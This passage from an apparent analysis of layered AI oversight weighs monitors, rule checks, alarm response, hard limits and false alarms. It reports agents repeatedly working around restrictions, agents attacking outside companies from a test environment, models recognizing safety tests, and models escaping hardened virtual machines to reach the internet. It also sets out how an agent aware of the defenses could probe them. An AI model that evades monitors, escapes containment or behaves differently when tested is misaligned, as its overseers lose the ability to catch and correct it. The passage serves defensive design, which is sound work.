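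Mixing different kinds of checks helps only if each one is good at its job. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions they had not been written for. They would do even worse against an attacker who knew the rules and could write an action that matches none of them. The premise about similar checks is therefore well supported for stacks of AI judges but much less so for mixed stacks, although nobody deliberately attacked Yang's mixed stack.

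### Repeated attempts and lasting responses

AI safeguards are vulnerable to repetition. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2025 that attackers with ten tries could still plant malicious instructions about half the time, although developers' figures had been improving slightly. Newer agents also repeat attempts without anyone telling them to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying.

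Inside an AI company, though, an agent may not get many attempts if somebody acts on the first alarm. The developer can pause every copy of the model at once, which no company can do to a group of outside hackers. Suppose each attempt has a chance $s$ of beating every check unnoticed and a chance $d$ of setting off an alarm. If the first alarm ends all attempts, the chance that the agent succeeds before then is

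$$\frac{s}{s+d}.$$

If $s$ is 0.1% and $d$ is 5%, the agent's chance of success is about 2%. The formula includes neither the price of an attempt nor the number of copies running, so cheap search alone doesn't improve that chance. If nobody responded to alarms, 1,000 attempts would give the agent a 63% chance of success.

The result depends heavily on how quickly people respond. If the company acts only on the tenth alarm, the agents' chance of success rises from 2% to about 18%. If it acts on the first alarm but the agents make another 100 attempts before anyone stops them, the chance is about 11%. OpenAI's decision in June to let a test run continue after an alert had the same effect as ignoring one of these alarms.

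A response also has to last, as full repair does in Lohn's detection model. OpenAI handled the persistent model well in this respect. After detecting the unwanted behavior, it paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

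OpenAI published that account on July 20, the day it linked its own tests to the attack on Hugging Face. The new safeguards were for internal use of one model, while the attack came from agents in a test environment. A lasting response in one part of a company may therefore do little to protect the rest. monika_j and Hobbhahn would have a developer first demonstrate that its monitors cover every internal use. If monitors cover 95% of agents' activity and miss 1% of the harm there, about 6% of all harm goes unnoticed, assuming harm is equally likely everywhere. Extra monitors on the same activity could not bring that below 5%. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before July 21.

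### When the watched system does the searching

An AI agent that works inside the company may already have access to documents or code that describe the defenses, which an outside attacker would have to discover. The agent can look for weaknesses while doing its ordinary work, and it may also detect when someone is testing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use, and *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses this problem as a limit on OpenAI's own tests.

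A model's ability to recognize tests could cause otherwise unrelated layers to fail together. Suppose a developer measures the miss rates of a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer in tests that the model recognizes. If the model misbehaves less skillfully in those tests than it would in real use, all three measured rates will be too low, and multiplying them compounds the error. For example, if each true rate is 20% instead of the measured 10%, three independent layers together miss eight times as much as expected.

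Defenders can keep some checks private, so an agent has to learn about them through live attempts that may set off alarms. But checks are harder to keep private if the same models help build them, and privacy also prevents outside experts from finding faults. The embedded evaluations that monika_j and Hobbhahn propose would avoid part of this problem by bringing independent evaluators into the company to test its claims. An agent's ability to recognize tests should also matter less if the tests closely resemble real work, though some differences will probably remain.

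There is good evidence that agents search for ways around restrictions, but not that they routinely conceal the search. In one of OpenAI's July examples, the model told its user that it was working around a safeguard. A monitor that reads what an agent writes has a good chance of catching that. An agent that searched just as persistently but hid the search would be much harder to catch, and the argument that search weakens layered defenses rests largely on inference for such an agent.

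### Measuring what a layer adds

If layers fail together, a developer should judge a stack by the attacks that all its layers miss. This is the best supported of the design principles that follow from the argument.

Yang took each possible group of three from four AI judges, found the dangerous actions that the group failed to stop, and counted how many of those a fourth layer would catch. Across the four groups, the remaining judge caught 22 and the fixed rules caught 86, even though the rules and the judges had similar miss rates on their own, at about 14% and 13%. Yang then added rules for cloud computing, which cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth. The larger rule set still caught only 86 of the actions the groups missed, because the judges were already catching what the new rules caught. A company that compared only separate miss rates could not have seen this, and would have paid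 for new rules that didn't improve the stack.

The advantage of the rules over the fourth judge depends partly on what counts as stopping an action. The figures above count an action as missed if a judge referred it to a human reviewer. If a referral counts as a catch, the rules add 31 catches and the fourth judge adds 21. A developer should therefore find out how often its reviewers stop the actions referred to them before it counts referrals as catches.

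Measuring how often every layer misses the same dangerous action takes a lot of data. Yang's five layers together missed two of 560 dangerous actions, or 0.4%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. Such figures can also go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most advanced systems.

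OpenAI says it tests its safeguards separately and end to end. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a complete argument from evidence like those that aviation and nuclear companies prepare. OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous. Even an imperfect one should help if it makes the company explain why its layers would not all fail together.

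### Feedback, alarms and training

An agent should learn as little as possible about which check stopped it, so that it cannot work on one check at a time. The evidence for this comes from mathematics and from cases such as the Wi-Fi PIN, so applying it to AI oversight is an inference. Withholding this information also prevents an agent from correcting an honest mistake. A company can reduce that problem by sending the details to the people who respond to alarms but not to the agent.

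The people who respond to alarms need the authority to stop every copy of a model, take away its access and keep it stopped until someone has repaired the weakness, so that each alarm sets the attacker back. The incidents at OpenAI provide some evidence for this, since the attack continued after alerts that led to little or no response, but we can only infer how much a stronger response would have helped. Stopping every copy is expensive if the alarm is false, so a company may want to pause one session after a doubtful alarm and reserve a full stop for a clear one.

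Developers should also keep some checks out of training. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model with harmful aims, and a check catches nine in ten of these models without flagging any good ones. A developer who keeps retraining until the check finds nothing will release a harmful model about 1.1% of the time. Repeating the same check after release adds nothing if it gives the same result. But a separate check that missed one in ten harmful models, independently of the first check, would leave about 0.1% of released models both harmful and undetected.

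In that example the model never learns to deceive the check, and training directly against a check could be worse. Dung and Mai warn that representation engineering, especially when combined with training, might teach a model to deceive more effectively. OpenAI discusses how to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide their behavior. Both concerns are plausible, but the advice to keep checks out of training is mostly an inference.

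Keeping checks out of training also conflicts to some extent with the need to learn from alarms. OpenAI found that when it improved a model's results on tests built from real failures, the model behaved more safely in use. A developer that never trained on what its monitors caught would lose that benefit. Training on some failures and reserving others, along with at least one check, for measurement seems a reasonable compromise. However, the reserved check becomes less independent each time the developer changes the model in response to what that check found.

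### Hard limits for the worst cases

For the most serious harms, developers should rely mainly on limiting what an AI system can reach. These limits hold whatever the system's aims are, whereas a monitor has to detect each new attempt. The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI support this fairly directly, because the agents could attack real companies only after they had internet access.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had moved training and testing into offline environments isolated by several layers. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the boundaries. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks, and OpenAI strengthened the defenses as it resumed training. Even a limit that looks absolute can have flaws, though the company could at least repair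 the ones it found before anything depended on the boundary.

Hard limits also make agents less useful, since much of their work requires files, accounts and the internet. A company that applied these limits everywhere would probably face pressure to make exceptions, and each exception is a possible way around the limits. That is a good reason to reserve the strictest limits for systems where a single failure would do the most damage, and to accept monitoring for the rest.

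### False alarms and tired reviewers

Adding checks also adds false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and five checks each wrongly flag one harmless action in a thousand. If the false alarms do not overlap, reviewers receive about 5,000 a day, or 500 for every harmful action. Five identical checks would all flag the same actions and produce only about 1,000 false alarms, but they would protect no better than one check. A more varied set of checks may therefore need more reviewers.

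Tired reviewers can easily cancel out what a new layer adds. Suppose a stack misses 2% of harmful actions, and reviewers correctly stop 95% of those it flags, so the company stops about 93% overall. A new layer halves the misses to 1%, but if the extra alarms lower the reviewers' success rate to 94%, the company still stops about 93%. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic's experience with approval requests is evidence that people pay less attention as requests increase.

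A company could cut false alarms by requiring two checks to agree before anyone investigates, but this gives up most of the protection that layers offer. If two independent checks each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1% when either can raise an alarm, but 19% when both must. Requiring agreement may make sense before a disruptive step such as stopping every agent, but not before a minor one such as pausing a single task.

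OpenAI's monitor for its persistent model pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. A false alarm disrupts little, but the value of the pause depends on users not resuming work out of habit. A developer could check this by measuring how often users resume sessions they should have stopped.
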